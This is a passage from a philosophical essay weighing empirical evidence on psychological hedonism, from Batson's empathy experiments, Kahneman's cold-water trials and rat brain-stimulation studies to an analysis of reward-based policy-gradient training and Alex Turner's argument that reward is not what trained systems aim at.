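Even if Cialdini's results are right, they don't support egoism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a 30-year-old who saves for her own old age is being self-interested because the 70-year-old will be *the same person*. Choosing a pair of overlapping circles doesn't show that a participant believes she and a stranger are the same person, and the philosopher Joshua May remarks that anyone who did believe this would be delusional. The theory is also odd when applied to Elaine, because a participant who really took Elaine's pain to be her own would expect the shocks to hurt her either way, and so would expect to gain little by swapping places.

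Many of these experiments were small. In 2018 McAuliffe and colleagues ran a larger online study with 680 people, which they preregistered by fixing their plan of analysis in advance. They found clear support for the link between empathy and helping, but hedonists can accept that link.

### What Batson's experiments leave open

Sober and Wilson thought that Batson had refuted some simple forms of egoism but not egoism itself, since other egoistic explanations remained. This was partly why they turned to their evolutionary argument. In *Altruism*, Stich, Doris and Roedder (2010) instead find the evolutionary arguments on both sides unconvincing and are "much more sanguine" about the experiments. In the later encyclopedia entry, Stich, Doris and their coauthors still call Batson's findings inconclusive.

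One of the encyclopedia's reasons is that participants may believe God knows what they decided, even when sealed envelopes hide it from other people. If they also believe that God punishes people for ignoring someone they feel sorry for, fear of punishment predicts Batson's results. Comparing religious participants with atheists could test this, but according to the encyclopedia, nobody has explored the hypothesis systematically.

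People may also help out of an ultimate desire to follow a moral principle or a social norm. This is a serious problem for Batson, who wants to establish altruism, but it doesn't help the hedonist. A woman who takes Elaine's shocks because she wants to be fair for its own sake isn't aiming at pleasure. Some helping may also come from the habit-based and Pavlovian systems that Haas described, without any ultimate desire, and that would count against hedonism too.

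The experiments don't show where a desire to help came from. Piccinini and Schulz (2019) argue that rewards can teach people to want someone else's welfare for its own sake, and they count the resulting desire as a "non-classical" form of altruism. Someone who acquired the desire this way would still behave as Batson predicts. So Batson's results are evidence against inferential hedonism but barely count against Garson's reinforcement hedonism.

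The experiments also provide little evidence about whether people always choose what they expect to be most rewarding. An empathic student who took Elaine's place may have expected to feel better than if she had left. The results make several explanations of this kind less likely, but the experimenters did not ask students how they expected to feel after each choice.

### Choosing the longer pain

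Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, measured how people felt second by second. Thirty-two male students each held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the experimenters raised the temperature to about 15 °C. The extra 30 seconds were still unpleasant, but less so for most students. The order of the trials varied. The students then chose which trial to repeat.

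The longer trial included all the pain of the shorter one plus more, yet 22 of the 32 participants chose it. In a repeat without the continuous ratings, 24 of 37 did. If people always chose the least painful option, nobody would have chosen the longer trial.

The researchers' explanation is that people judge a past experience mainly by its worst moment and its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted. On a scale from 0 to 14, average discomfort after a minute was about 8.4 in the short trial and 8.3 in the long one, where it then fell to about 5.7. Averaging the worst moment and the last gives roughly 8.4 for the short trial and 7.0 for the long one, so people should remember the long trial as less unpleasant. But if discomfort fell steadily, it averaged 7.0 during the extra 30 seconds, so the long trial added a lot of pain. The explanation also fits the differences between students. Among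 the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least 2 points, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the other 11.

This result refutes the claim that people always choose what will *actually* be most pleasant, but not the claim that they choose what they *expect* to be most pleasant, because the students misremembered the discomfort. On average they said the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, and they nearly always chose the trial they remembered as easier.

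However, the students made these comparisons after choosing, so some may have adjusted their answers to fit their choices. Kahneman and colleagues note that the students didn't seem to distort their judgements of duration in this way, which makes the problem somewhat less likely.

The researchers doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have chosen to keep his hand in the water. A student might therefore expect the long trial to be less unpleasant when he compares his memories of the two trials, but expect its last 30 seconds to be worse than a towel when he thinks about them separately. Most of the students could tell that the long trial had lasted longer, but they didn't use this knowledge. If what a person expects depends on how the question is put, anyone who claims that people do what they expect to be most rewarding needs to specify which expectation they mean.

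### Paying to spare a stranger

Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014), in *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, put a price on other people's pain. Participants chose between different amounts of money and different numbers of painful electric shocks. They always kept the money themselves, but the shocks went either to them or to an anonymous stranger. Medical Xpress (2014) reports the average prices:

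| | Shocks to oneself | Shocks to a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay to prevent 20 shocks | £4 (20p each) | £8 (40p each) |
| Would need in order to add 20 shocks | £6 (30p each) | £10 (50p each) |

Participants paid twice as much to protect a stranger as to protect themselves. If they had cared only about money and their own physical comfort, they would have paid nothing to protect the stranger.

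A hedonist would naturally reply that the participants were paying to avoid guilt. A participant can't feel the stranger's shock, so on this view guilt and similar feelings must account for the whole 40p. If prices are a fair measure of expected displeasure, she expects the guilt from shocking the stranger once to be twice as bad as getting the shock herself. That isn't absurd, since a shock is over quickly and guilt can last for hours.

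The same participants gave an average of only 20 per cent of their winnings to charity. Perhaps keeping money from a charity makes people feel less guilty than hurting someone does. Or perhaps they have an ultimate desire not to hurt people and a weaker one to benefit them. The prices are compatible with either explanation. *Modeling Morality in 3‐D* (2018) describes the model that best fitted the choices, in which each person has one number for aversion to her own pain and another for aversion to a stranger's. These numbers are inferred from her choices, like the economist's utilities, so they don't show what she expected to feel.

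Volz, Welborn and colleagues (2017), in *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*, confirmed the main result with 63 people and also tested the reverse trade, in which the participant would get the shocks and a stranger would get the money. Participants turned down more offers when a stranger would get the shocks and they would get the money than when they would get both, but they turned down the most offers in the reverse trade. They still accepted some of these, so they were willing to suffer a little for someone else's profit. The people who gave up the most money to spare the stranger weren't especially willing to take shocks to enrich him.

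This makes it harder to explain the results by a general pleasure in helping. Guilt explains them quite well, because people usually feel guiltier about causing harm than about failing to provide a benefit. A rule against hurting people explains them equally well.

Another comparison is harder for the hedonist to explain. When a stranger was going to receive the shocks, participants accepted about as many offers when they got the money themselves as when the stranger got it. Someone choosing for her own pleasure should prefer to get the money herself. The hedonist can reply that profiting from another person's pain feels bad enough to cancel out the pleasure of the money, but it would be quite a coincidence if the two balanced. However, the difference in acceptance only narrowly missed statistical significance, so this is weak evidence against hedonism.

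Later work has found the same preference for sparing others. *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* (2020) used an online version of the task with imaginary money and shocks. People chose fewer shocks and less money in 46 per cent of trials when the shocks were for a stranger, and in 37 per cent when the shocks were for themselves. Researchers still use the task with real shocks. In *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* (2025), the experimenters promised participants that their decisions would be anonymous and confidential, which reduces the fear of what others will think but not the fear of feeling guilty.

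### What a decisive experiment would need

A better test would combine real choices like those Crockett studied with forecasts like those Benjamin and colleagues collected in their surveys. Just before choosing, participants would rate how they expect each option to make them feel over a stated period, including any guilt or pride. The experimenters should omit the ratings on some trials to check whether asking for them changes the choices.

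Suppose a participant can keep £8 and let a stranger receive 20 shocks, or give up the money and spare him. She rates how pleasant she expects each option to be overall, giving +2 to keeping the money and −1 to giving it up. If she then gives it up, she has chosen the option she expected to be less pleasant. A single choice like this could be a slip or the result of a careless rating, but the experimenters can estimate how common such errors are from trials in which only she receives the shocks. If she chooses the lower-rated option on 5 per cent of those trials, but on 30 per cent of the trials in which a stranger would suffer, carelessness is a poor explanation for the difference. The hedonist would have to show that she had left part of her guilt out of the ratings.

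## Experiments on animals and the brain

A hedonist can explain many human choices by assuming unmeasured guilt or pride. This is harder with a rat. Experimenters can control almost everything a rat has experienced and can switch parts of its brain on and off. But they can't ask it what it expects to enjoy, so they have to infer that from its history and behaviour.

### Rats that stimulated their own brains

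In the early 1950s, the psychologist James Olds put an electrode into a rat's brain at McGill University, aiming for a region that controls sleep but missing it. Thompson's biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999) quotes his account of the experiments that followed. Whenever the rat went to one corner of a box, Olds gave its brain a mild electric shock, and the rat kept going back there. Olds later withheld its food for 24 hours and put it in a T-shaped runway with food at the end of both arms. If it turned right, it got the brain stimulation halfway along that arm. The rat learned to go to that point and stop, and it never went on to the food.

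*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported that electrical stimulation of the brain could act as a reward. In later experiments, rats stimulated their own brains by stepping on a pedal. Once a rat was used to the box, it pressed an inactive pedal about five times an hour. With electrodes in the most effective places, rats pressed up to 7,000 times an hour, according to *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958). One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then started again.

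To test whether the rats were pressing the pedal out of some compulsion caused by the small box, Olds had hungry rats run a maze to reach the pedal. Their first run of the day took over 100 seconds on the first day. By the fourth day it took 12 seconds, although they had received no stimulation since the day before. In another test, rats had to cross an electrified grid to get more stimulation. They tolerated more painful shocks than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours would accept for food.

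Olds thought these results supported hedonism. The dominant theory at the time was that pain and bodily need drive animals to act, and that reward is merely a reduction in that drive. On this theory, adding stimulation to the brain shouldn't be rewarding. Olds also found separate places for reward and punishment. In one early experiment, stimulation attracted the rats at 36 of 76 sites and repelled them at 11. This fitted the older idea that animals seek pleasure as well as avoid pain. Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, credits Olds and Milner with having "brought pleasure into the brain".

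But the rats' behaviour shows only that they would work hard for the stimulation. If the sole evidence that it felt good is that they worked for it, hedonism is true of them by definition. The electrode may instead have made the rats seek something without giving them much pleasure. Olds noticed that after its first stimulation a rat would sniff in every corner and handle whatever was in its path. According to *Seeking motivation and reward*, later researchers found that this kind of stimulation generally makes animals explore and work harder for other rewards.

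### Measuring "liking" and "wanting" separately

To tell these explanations apart, researchers need a sign of pleasure that doesn't depend on how hard an animal works. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge relies on facial reactions to taste. A rat with something sweet in its mouth sticks out its tongue rhythmically and licks its paws, and a rat with something bitter gapes and shakes its head. Human babies and apes react similarly. Berridge uses these reactions to measure what he calls "liking". He measures "wanting" by whether an animal approaches a reward or a cue for it, and by how hard it works to get the reward. He puts both words in quotation marks because he thinks the processes can occur without conscious feeling.

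Until the late 1980s, Berridge believed that wanting and liking always went together, and that dopamine, a chemical that some nerve cells use to signal to others, produced pleasure. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) describes the experiments that changed his mind. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine stopped trying to eat, but their facial reactions to sweetness were normal. When an electrode stimulated the dopamine system, rats became very keen to eat but showed no increase in "liking" for the food.

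Other interventions do increase "liking". Berridge Lab's *Neuroscience of Liking and Wanting* describes regions of the rat brain, each about a cubic millimetre, where opioids and similar chemicals can double or triple facial reactions to a pleasant taste.

Studies of people have also found that wanting and liking can be separated. Drugs that block dopamine receptors reduce how much more of a food or drug people say they want, but not how much they say they like it. When amphetamine raises dopamine, the size of the rise predicts how much people like the drug poorly, but it better predicts how much more of it they want.

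These findings count against the idea that the strength of a desire simply reflects how pleasant its object is. But the maximising claim is about *expected* pleasure, and a facial reaction to sugar in the mouth doesn't show how much pleasure the animal expected. A counterexample to that claim would need an animal that has good reason to expect something unpleasant and pursues it anyway.

### Rats that returned to a shock rod

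Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, came close to producing one. They injected a virus into the central amygdala, a small region deep in the brain that is involved in both fear and reward. In 39 rats, the virus carried a gene that makes nerve cells respond to light, so that a laser shining through an implanted fibre could activate the cells. Another 16 rats served as controls. They had the same surgery and laser light, but their virus lacked the gene.

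In the first experiment, rats could put their noses into one hole for a sugar pellet or another for an infusion of cocaine. Of 11 rats with the gene, five received laser stimulation whenever they earned sugar, and six whenever they earned cocaine. Of five control rats, two received the laser with sugar and three with cocaine. Every rat first learned to earn both rewards. In each test session, it had to take each reward twice before making up to ten free choices. By the fourth day, the rats with the gene were choosing whichever reward came with the laser 87 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for the controls.

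A hedonist can say that the laser made the sugar or cocaine more enjoyable. But an earlier experiment found that stimulating this region made rats pursue sugar more without increasing their facial "liking" reactions to it.

The second experiment replaced the rewards with something painful. A metal rod wrapped in electrified wire stuck out 9 cm into a chamber, and the laser came on whenever a rat was within 2 cm of it. The rod took up less than 2 per cent of the floor, so it was easy to avoid. Control rats touched it once or twice, then stayed as far away as they could for the rest of the 20-minute session. Many pushed bedding over it, which is how rats normally defend themselves against a threat.

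Rats with the gene kept going back to the rod. They received an average of five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. They flinched at each shock just as the controls did, but usually returned within seconds or minutes. About two-thirds of them nibbled or chewed the rod, which none of the controls did.

The number of rats behind these results depends on the measure. Warlow and colleagues list 25 rats with the gene and 11 controls in their methods, but their main comparisons of touching and chewing use 16 and 6, and their day-by-day count of chewing covers 21 rats with the gene. They also ran further tests to check other explanations:

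| Test | Explanation under test | Result for rats with the gene |
|---|---|---|
| Similar rod with no shock | The laser makes any nearby object attractive | They never chewed it, and touched it no more than controls did |
| Wooden block | The laser simply makes rats chew | They chewed it no more than usual |
| Barrier in front of the rod | Rats just can't pull away from something they are already near | All five climbed over it, about five times each |
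| Shock rod with the laser off | The rats had learned to like the rod, or couldn't tell that it hurt | Seven of eight touched it less than half as often, and they began to bury it |
| Laser on its own | The stimulation is itself a reward | Only seven of 29 worked to get it |

The most informative of these tests used a rod that gave no shock. If the laser made being near the rod feel good, the harmless rod should have been at least as attractive, since it came with the same laser and no pain. But the rats showed little interest in it, so the shock was somehow part of the attraction.

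Numbness is also unlikely to be the main explanation. In a separate experiment, Warlow and colleagues paired the same stimulation with a tone that came before an unavoidable foot shock. The stimulation made rats freeze for longer when they heard the tone, which suggests it made them more afraid. It may still have dulled the pain in a few rats, since the three that worked hardest for the laser alone also chewed the rod for much longer than the others. The barrier result is tentative because there were only five rats in each group and the difference in the number of shocks was not statistically significant.

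By the third day these rats had plenty of evidence that the rod hurt, and they had a safe alternative everywhere else in the chamber. If they expected anything when they approached the rod, it should have been a shock. Warlow and colleagues doubt that they were seeking the pain itself. The rats sniffed closely around the rod, and sometimes held back a paw as if to avoid touching it. A hedonist could therefore say that they enjoyed investigating the rod and hoped to avoid a shock. But 95 per cent of approaches to within 2 cm led to a shock, so for approaching to be worthwhile on average, the rats would have needed to enjoy investigating the rod almost as much as they disliked the shock. This can't be ruled out, because nobody measured their facial reactions while they investigated it.

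### Dopamine as a prediction error

Many neuroscientists think dopamine mainly carries a signal for learning. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded from dopamine cells in monkeys. The cells fired in a burst when a monkey got juice it wasn't expecting. Once the monkey learned that a light came before the juice, the cells fired when the light came on instead. If the juice then didn't arrive, they fired less at the moment it was due.

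These cells seem to signal a *prediction error*, the difference between the reward the animal gets and the reward it predicted. A simple learning rule uses the error to correct the prediction:

new prediction = old prediction + learning rate × (reward − old prediction).

Suppose a monkey predicts a reward of 4 when it sees the light, gets juice worth 10, and has a learning rate of 0.2. The error is 10 − 4 = 6, and the new prediction is 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 5.2. If the monkey keeps getting the same juice after the light, the prediction approaches 10 and the error approaches 0.

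The prediction error can't be the monkey's pleasure, because the monkey presumably still enjoys juice that it fully expected. The monkey also doesn't have to aim at prediction errors to learn from them. If it aimed at them, it would get bored with reliable juice and look for surprises.

This theory could be a problem for reinforcement hedonism, because the dopamine signal might strengthen desires without pleasure. Garson thinks the evidence on this isn't decisive. Researchers also disagree about dopamine's role in learning. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, argued that dopamine makes rewards and their cues attractive but doesn't produce pleasure or learning.

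### A cue for salt that rats had only disliked

The two accounts of dopamine make different predictions about a cue that has only come before something unpleasant. If the cue's value comes entirely from past errors, it should remain unattractive until the animal has a better experience. *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) tested this with 12 rats.

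In one experiment, a metal lever slid into a rat's chamber with a distinctive sound, and then a pump squirted water about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. The rats reacted to it with disgust. Sugar water followed a second lever, and nothing followed a third. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

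The researchers then gave the rats injections that made their bodies crave salt, a state these rats had never been in. The next day they presented the levers without liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared that day, the rats approached it, sniffing and nibbling it. Their interest in the other two levers did not increase. Several days later, when the rats' salt levels were back to normal, the salt lever attracted them much less.

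The simple learning rule can't explain this. The rats hadn't tasted the salt since the injections, so they had no new reward to calculate an error from. Robinson and Berridge use a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* that adds the body's current state to what the animal has learned. In its simplest form, the attraction of the cue is *r* + log *κ*, where *r* is its learned value and *κ* (kappa) represents the state. Normally *κ* is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so a cue with a learned value of −2 has an attraction of −2. If craving raises *κ* to 20, whose natural logarithm is about 3, the attraction rises to about +1. Robinson and Berridge didn't measure *κ* independently, so the formula describes the reversal but doesn't predict its size.

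Learning theories can also take bodily need into account. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* adds a term for how far the body is from its ideal state. Dopamine may not be essential for a craving for salt. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports no effect on rats' appetite for salt when dopamine receptors were blocked in the nucleus accumbens, one of the main areas that receive dopamine.

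The result is a serious problem for the backward-looking version of hedonism. Past pleasure can't have produced the rats' attraction to the lever, because they had never enjoyed the salt.

It is much less of a problem for the forward-looking version. Over 80 per cent of the rats made "liking" faces towards the end of the lever's appearances, before they had tasted salt in their new state. When the salt came later that day, they mostly liked it. So a hedonist can say that the rats correctly expected the salt to taste good.

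But if the rats expected this, they should also have been willing to do other things to get salt. Robinson and Berridge point to earlier experiments in which newly salt-deprived rats didn't work harder at an action that had previously produced salt until they had tasted salt while deprived. This suggests that a cue can attract a rat that hasn't worked out that the cue's consequences are now good. The evidence is mixed, because in other experiments salt-deprived rats did press more on a lever that was distinctively associated with salt.

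### Habits that outlast the reward

The psychologist Anthony Dickinson explains results like these by distinguishing two systems. One represents goals and how to reach them, and the other consists of reflexes, learned associations and habits. In an experiment that Garson describes, Dickinson let a rat drink sugar water and made it nauseous hours later. The rat still went after the sugar water at the next chance, and lost interest only after tasting it again and feeling sick at once. Dickinson thinks pleasure and pain exist to correct an animal's goals in this way. On his view, the rat wants sugar water, not pleasure, but feeling sick changes what it wants.

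If rats always did what they expected to be most rewarding, they would stop working for a food once they had learned that it made them ill. In 1982 Christopher Adams tested this after different amounts of practice. He trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then taught some of them to avoid the pellets by making them ill after they ate them. He then gave all the rats the lever again without any pellets, so that they couldn't learn anything new from pressing it. Among rats that had earned 100 pellets in training, those that had learned to avoid the pellets pressed less than those that hadn't. The two groups pressed about as much as each other if they had earned 500.

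The well-practised rats pressed out of habit, and a habit is the kind of stored value that Haas uses to explain akrasia. They may have predicted nothing when they pressed, or their prediction may have made no difference. In both cases the maximising claim is false of them, unless its defenders restrict it to actions that an animal chooses by considering the outcome.

Pigeons can behave even more wastefully. In 1969 David and Harriet Williams lit up a disc for a few seconds before giving pigeons grain. If a pigeon pecked the disc, the light went out and no grain came, so pigeons did best by not pecking. They pecked anyway, and lost a lot of food. Their tendency to peck at whatever signals food seems to have been stronger than the effect of losing the grain. But if they hadn't worked out that pecking stopped the grain from coming, they weren't knowingly giving anything up.

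Habits like the rats' have been surprisingly difficult to show in people. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained people to press buttons for snacks, then let them eat one of the snacks until they were tired of it. After one day of training, people pressed less for that snack, but after three days they kept pressing for it. However, in 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which longer training failed to produce such a habit. Robert Hardwick and colleagues had more success in 2019 when they gave people very little time to respond. Well-practised people then tended to make the old response even though it was now wrong, but they could avoid the mistake when they had more time.

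So people may have many habits that they usually overrule when they have time to think. Such habits are enough to refute the claim that people always do what they expect to be most rewarding, but they aren't good evidence that people deliberately choose what they expect to enjoy less.

### The missing human case

The hedonist's best reply is that nobody knows what the animals expected. He can add that his claim is about how motivation normally works, and that a laser in the amygdala interferes with this. This is reasonable if he limits his claim to healthy human beings. Someone who says that *every* agent *always* takes the most rewarding option can't make the same reply, because the rats that climbed a barrier to reach the rod seem to have been acting rather than just twitching.

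Hedonists can point out that the neuroscience literature contains no well-documented case of a human being who wants something while expecting no pleasure from it. Garson noted this gap, relying on Berridge himself. The separation of "wanting" from "liking" in the brain shows that such a person is possible in principle, but not that one has ever existed.

Garson thinks only such a case would decisively refute inferential hedonism. The maximising claim is easier to refute, because a knowing-choice case can count against it even if the person expects *some* pleasure from what she does. The absence of Garson's ideal case is therefore weaker support for the maximising claim than for inferential hedonism.

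Some experiments on cocaine users come close to Garson's case. Berridge reports that, under some conditions, users will work for infusions of cocaine and choose them over salt water, even when the dose is too low for them to feel any effect. Pleasure doesn't seem to explain their preference. But the maximising claim allows an agent to pick either of two equally good options, so it is consistent with this preference if the users expected the same pleasure from both infusions.

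### Patients with Parkinson's disease

People with Parkinson's disease lose dopamine cells, and doctors treat them with drugs that replace or imitate dopamine. According to Berridge, at least 15 per cent of patients who take the newer drugs that act directly on dopamine receptors develop compulsions, especially at high doses. These may involve gambling, shopping, sex, hobbies or taking far more medication than their doctors intended. The compulsions usually fade when doctors reduce or stop the drug, which is good evidence that the drug causes them.

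Berridge says that these patients don't seem to get more pleasure than before from what they pursue, and that they often find the urges disturbing. Garson discusses patients who abuse L-DOPA, an older drug that the brain converts into dopamine. Some seem to want more of it compulsively without greatly enjoying it, and they may recognise this themselves.

These patients are the closest we have to the missing human case, but people who "don't greatly enjoy" what they do may still expect some pleasure from it. A patient who gambles away his savings may look forward to each bet. He may also find the urge so unpleasant that giving in to it is a relief, in which case Locke's drunkard is a better comparison than Warlow's rats.

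Other patients seem to have the opposite problem. Berridge describes studies in which many people with schizophrenia or untreated Parkinson's disease rated ice cream and other simple pleasures as highly as anyone else while they were having them, but didn't care much about getting them. If such a patient stays in his chair even though he knows he would enjoy the ice cream more, the maximising claim is false of him. But some researchers call his condition "anticipatory anhedonia", which suggests that he may not expect the enjoyment at all.

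Researchers could ask people in both groups how they expected each option to make them feel before they chose, which they can't do with a rat. If a gambler on dopamine drugs kept playing even though he expected to feel better going home, after allowing for the relief playing would bring from the urge, that would be a knowing-choice case. If he did this only on a higher dose, it would also suggest that the drug had changed what he wanted without making him expect to enjoy it.

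## What training by reward does and does not guarantee

Engineers write the rule by which a machine learns from reward, so anyone can use that rule to work out some of what the machine will and won't do. This is harder with rats and gamblers, whose learning rules researchers can only guess at.

People who say that a system trained by reward "maximises reward" may mean any of three things:

1. The policy earns the highest possible reward in the situations it meets in training.
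2. It goes on earning the highest possible reward in new situations.
3. It represents reward and aims at it.

Suppose engineers train a robot to put balls in a basket by rewarding it for each ball, and all the training balls are red. The robot learns to collect every ball, so it earns the highest possible reward in training. In a new room, it ignores the blue balls and fills the basket with red apples, so it no longer earns a high reward. Another robot collects balls of every colour and earns the highest reward in new rooms too, but it may be aiming only to put balls in baskets, without representing the reward at all. A third robot could aim at reward but earn very little because it is clumsy and keeps dropping the balls.

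### Where the reward enters

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is one of the simplest ways to train a policy by reward. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the basis for PPO and GRPO, two algorithms widely used in *post-training*, the stage at which developers adjust an already capable language model.

A policy has adjustable numbers, its parameters *θ*, which fix the probability *π*(*a* | *x*) that it takes action *a* on input *x*. In REINFORCE the policy takes an action, the training process scores it with a reward *r*, and the parameters change:

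new *θ* = old *θ* + *α* × *r* × ∇ log *π*(*a* | *x*).

The last term, the gradient, is the direction in which a small change to the parameters would most increase the (log) probability of the action just taken. The learning rate *α* sets the size of the step, and the reward multiplies it, so the same action changes the parameters twice as much if it earns 2 as it does if it earns 1, and not at all if it earns 0. Huang and colleagues point out that if a model's answers score 1 when correct and 0 otherwise, a batch without a single correct answer produces no change.

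The reward appears in the update, but it doesn't appear in *π*(*a* | *x*), so the policy can choose actions without ever receiving it. (Engineers can choose to feed past rewards back in as an input, and this makes a difference, as a later example shows.)

### A policy that never finds the better option

Even the claim about training can fail in a simple case. Suppose option A always gives a reward of 1 and option B always gives a reward of 2, and the policy starts by choosing B with probability 0.001. The policy has a single parameter *θ*, with *π*(B) = 1 / (1 + e^−*θ*), and the learning rate is 1.

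For this policy the gradient is 1 − *π*(B) = 0.999 when it chooses B and −*π*(B) = −0.001 when it chooses A. Choosing B therefore raises *θ* by 2 × 0.999 = 1.998, and choosing A lowers it by 1 × 0.001 = 0.001. The average change on the first trial is

0.001 × 1.998 − 0.999 × 0.001 ≈ +0.001,

which is positive, so the average update favours B.

But the average combines a rare large step towards B with a very common small step away from it. If B's probability stayed at 0.001, the chance of never trying it in 500 trials would be 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent. In fact, each rewarded choice of A lowers B's probability slightly, so after 500 choices of A in a row it is about 1 in 1,500. The policy never tries B in about 67 per cent of 500-trial runs, and in those runs it gets half the reward it could.

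Practical algorithms usually subtract a *baseline*, such as the average recent reward, before multiplying. With a baseline of 1, choosing A doesn't change the policy, and the 61 per cent figure is exact. Choosing A then no longer makes B less likely, but the baseline doesn't get the policy to try B.

### When the better option wins in the end

If training goes on for long enough, this policy does try B. After *t* choices of A in a row, the probability of choosing B next is about 1 / (1,000 + *t*), and the chance that a run has still not tried B is about 1,000 / (1,000 + *t*). About one in ten runs have not tried B after 9,000 trials, and this share keeps shrinking towards zero.

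*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) contains a general proof that a policy trained on a *bandit* by this kind of gradient update settles on the best option with probability 1, given unlimited time. A bandit is a problem with a fixed set of options, each of which gives a possibly random reward, like a row of slot machines. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the result to arbitrary learning rates. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) covers policies that score options by features the options share, so changing one option's score also changes others. That proof needs further assumptions and a suitably chosen learning rate.

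A small change to the algorithm can remove the guarantee. The *natural* policy gradient rescales each update so that the policy keeps changing quickly even when it already selects one action almost every time. In the example, each choice of A would lower *θ* by about 1 instead of 0.001, dividing B's odds by about 2.7. The chance of ever trying B would be roughly 0.001 × (1 + 0.37 + 0.14 + …) ≈ 0.0016, so in about 998 runs out of 1,000 the agent would never try B, however long the run lasted.

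*Beyond variance reduction* (2020) includes a proof that natural policy gradient can pick the worse of two options forever when the rewards are 1 and 0 and the baseline is a fixed negative number. Subtracting a baseline of −1 turns those rewards into 2 and 1, so the problem is the same as this one. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) attributes the difference between plain and natural policy gradient to the "committal rate", roughly how fast a policy becomes certain of an option if it happens to keep choosing it. Plain policy gradient commits slowly enough to try the other options again, but natural policy gradient does not.

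Convergence theorems show that training by reward does produce a reward-maximising policy in some cases. But they assume that the same choice keeps recurring and that training never stops. They also concern only whether a policy earns the most reward in training. If a policy has converged on option B and someone swaps the payoffs after training ends, it will keep choosing B because nothing is updating it any more.

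### Recent results on post-training

Language models are a harder case because the options are complete responses, which are too numerous to list. But a pretrained model has the advantage of already producing some good responses. The policy in the example got stuck because it started with a one-in-a-thousand chance of choosing B, so a better start might solve the problem.

Huang and colleagues prove that training by reward can be very slow even when the base model often gives a best response. In the case they construct, it does so at least one time in six, and REINFORCE uses the exact average update at every step, which removes all sampling luck. Getting within *ε* of the highest reward can still take a number of steps that grows exponentially with 1/√*ε*. Reducing *ε* to a quarter of its size doubles the exponent, which roughly squares the number of steps.

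The average reward rises throughout, but the best response becomes exponentially rare before it recovers. Huang and colleagues call this "coverage collapse". Some invented numbers show how it can begin. Suppose a model gives a good response worth 0.9 on 60 per cent of attempts and the best response, worth 1, on 20 per cent. The remaining 20 per cent are spread over thousands of worthless responses. The average reward is 0.54 + 0.2 = 0.74. The exact update raises a response's score in proportion to its probability times the amount by which it beats the average:

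- good response: 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.74) = 0.096
- best response: 0.2 × (1 − 0.74) = 0.052

A response becomes more likely only if its score rises by more than the probability-weighted average rise, which here is 0.6 × 0.096 + 0.2 × 0.052 = 0.068. The best response's score rises by less than that, so the model becomes less likely to give it, even though training has made the model better on average.

In Huang and colleagues' case, drawing 20 responses from the original model and keeping the highest-scoring one would find a best response about 97 per cent of the time (1 − (5/6)²⁰), without any training.

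Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the base model. In the constructed case, this doesn't protect the best response, because a penalty weak enough to allow much improvement is also too weak to prevent the collapse. It does help to periodically reset the penalty's reference point to the most recent policy. Each stage then makes only a small, safe improvement, but the improvements add up. With such resets, simplified versions of PPO and GRPO reach near-optimal reward in a number of steps that grows roughly with 1/*ε*³ rather than exponentially.

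This is good evidence that reset methods are better at getting reward in training. But the guarantee holds only if training changes nothing except the policy's weights on a fixed set of features learned in pretraining, and the reward is a weighted sum of those same features. Developers usually train much more of the network than that, and there is no reason to expect the reward from a grader that runs ten tests on a program to be a weighted sum of those features.

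### Turner's argument that reward is not the target

None of these theorems is about what a policy aims at. In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that a clever enough system trained by reward wouldn't come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. He thought many people had taken it for granted that such a system would want reward. He was mostly discussing methods like REINFORCE and PPO, which don't build planning into the system.

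Turner argued that reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action. Suppose a person trains a robot to tidy up by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment the robot's network was probably processing rubbish and bins, so the update strengthens something like "if there is rubbish ahead, grab it". It can't strengthen a thought about the button if the network had no such thought. Nobody expects a robot trained in a room with blue walls to end up wanting blue walls, and Turner saw no more reason to expect it to end up wanting button presses.

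The robot may later become clever enough to work out what the button does, but Turner thought it would still have little reason to press it. Pressing the button would train the robot to press it again, and a robot that cared about buttons would stop tidying up. A robot that wants tidy rooms should avoid that, much as a parent might refuse heroin because he doesn't want to end up caring more about heroin than about his children.

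Someone who holds the opposite view might cite the convergence theorems. Turner answered that if those theorems applied to people, learning would turn everyone into a drug addict, since the reward is available. People avoid addiction because they never try most drugs. The two-option example supports him, because B's higher payoff has no effect on a policy that never chooses B.

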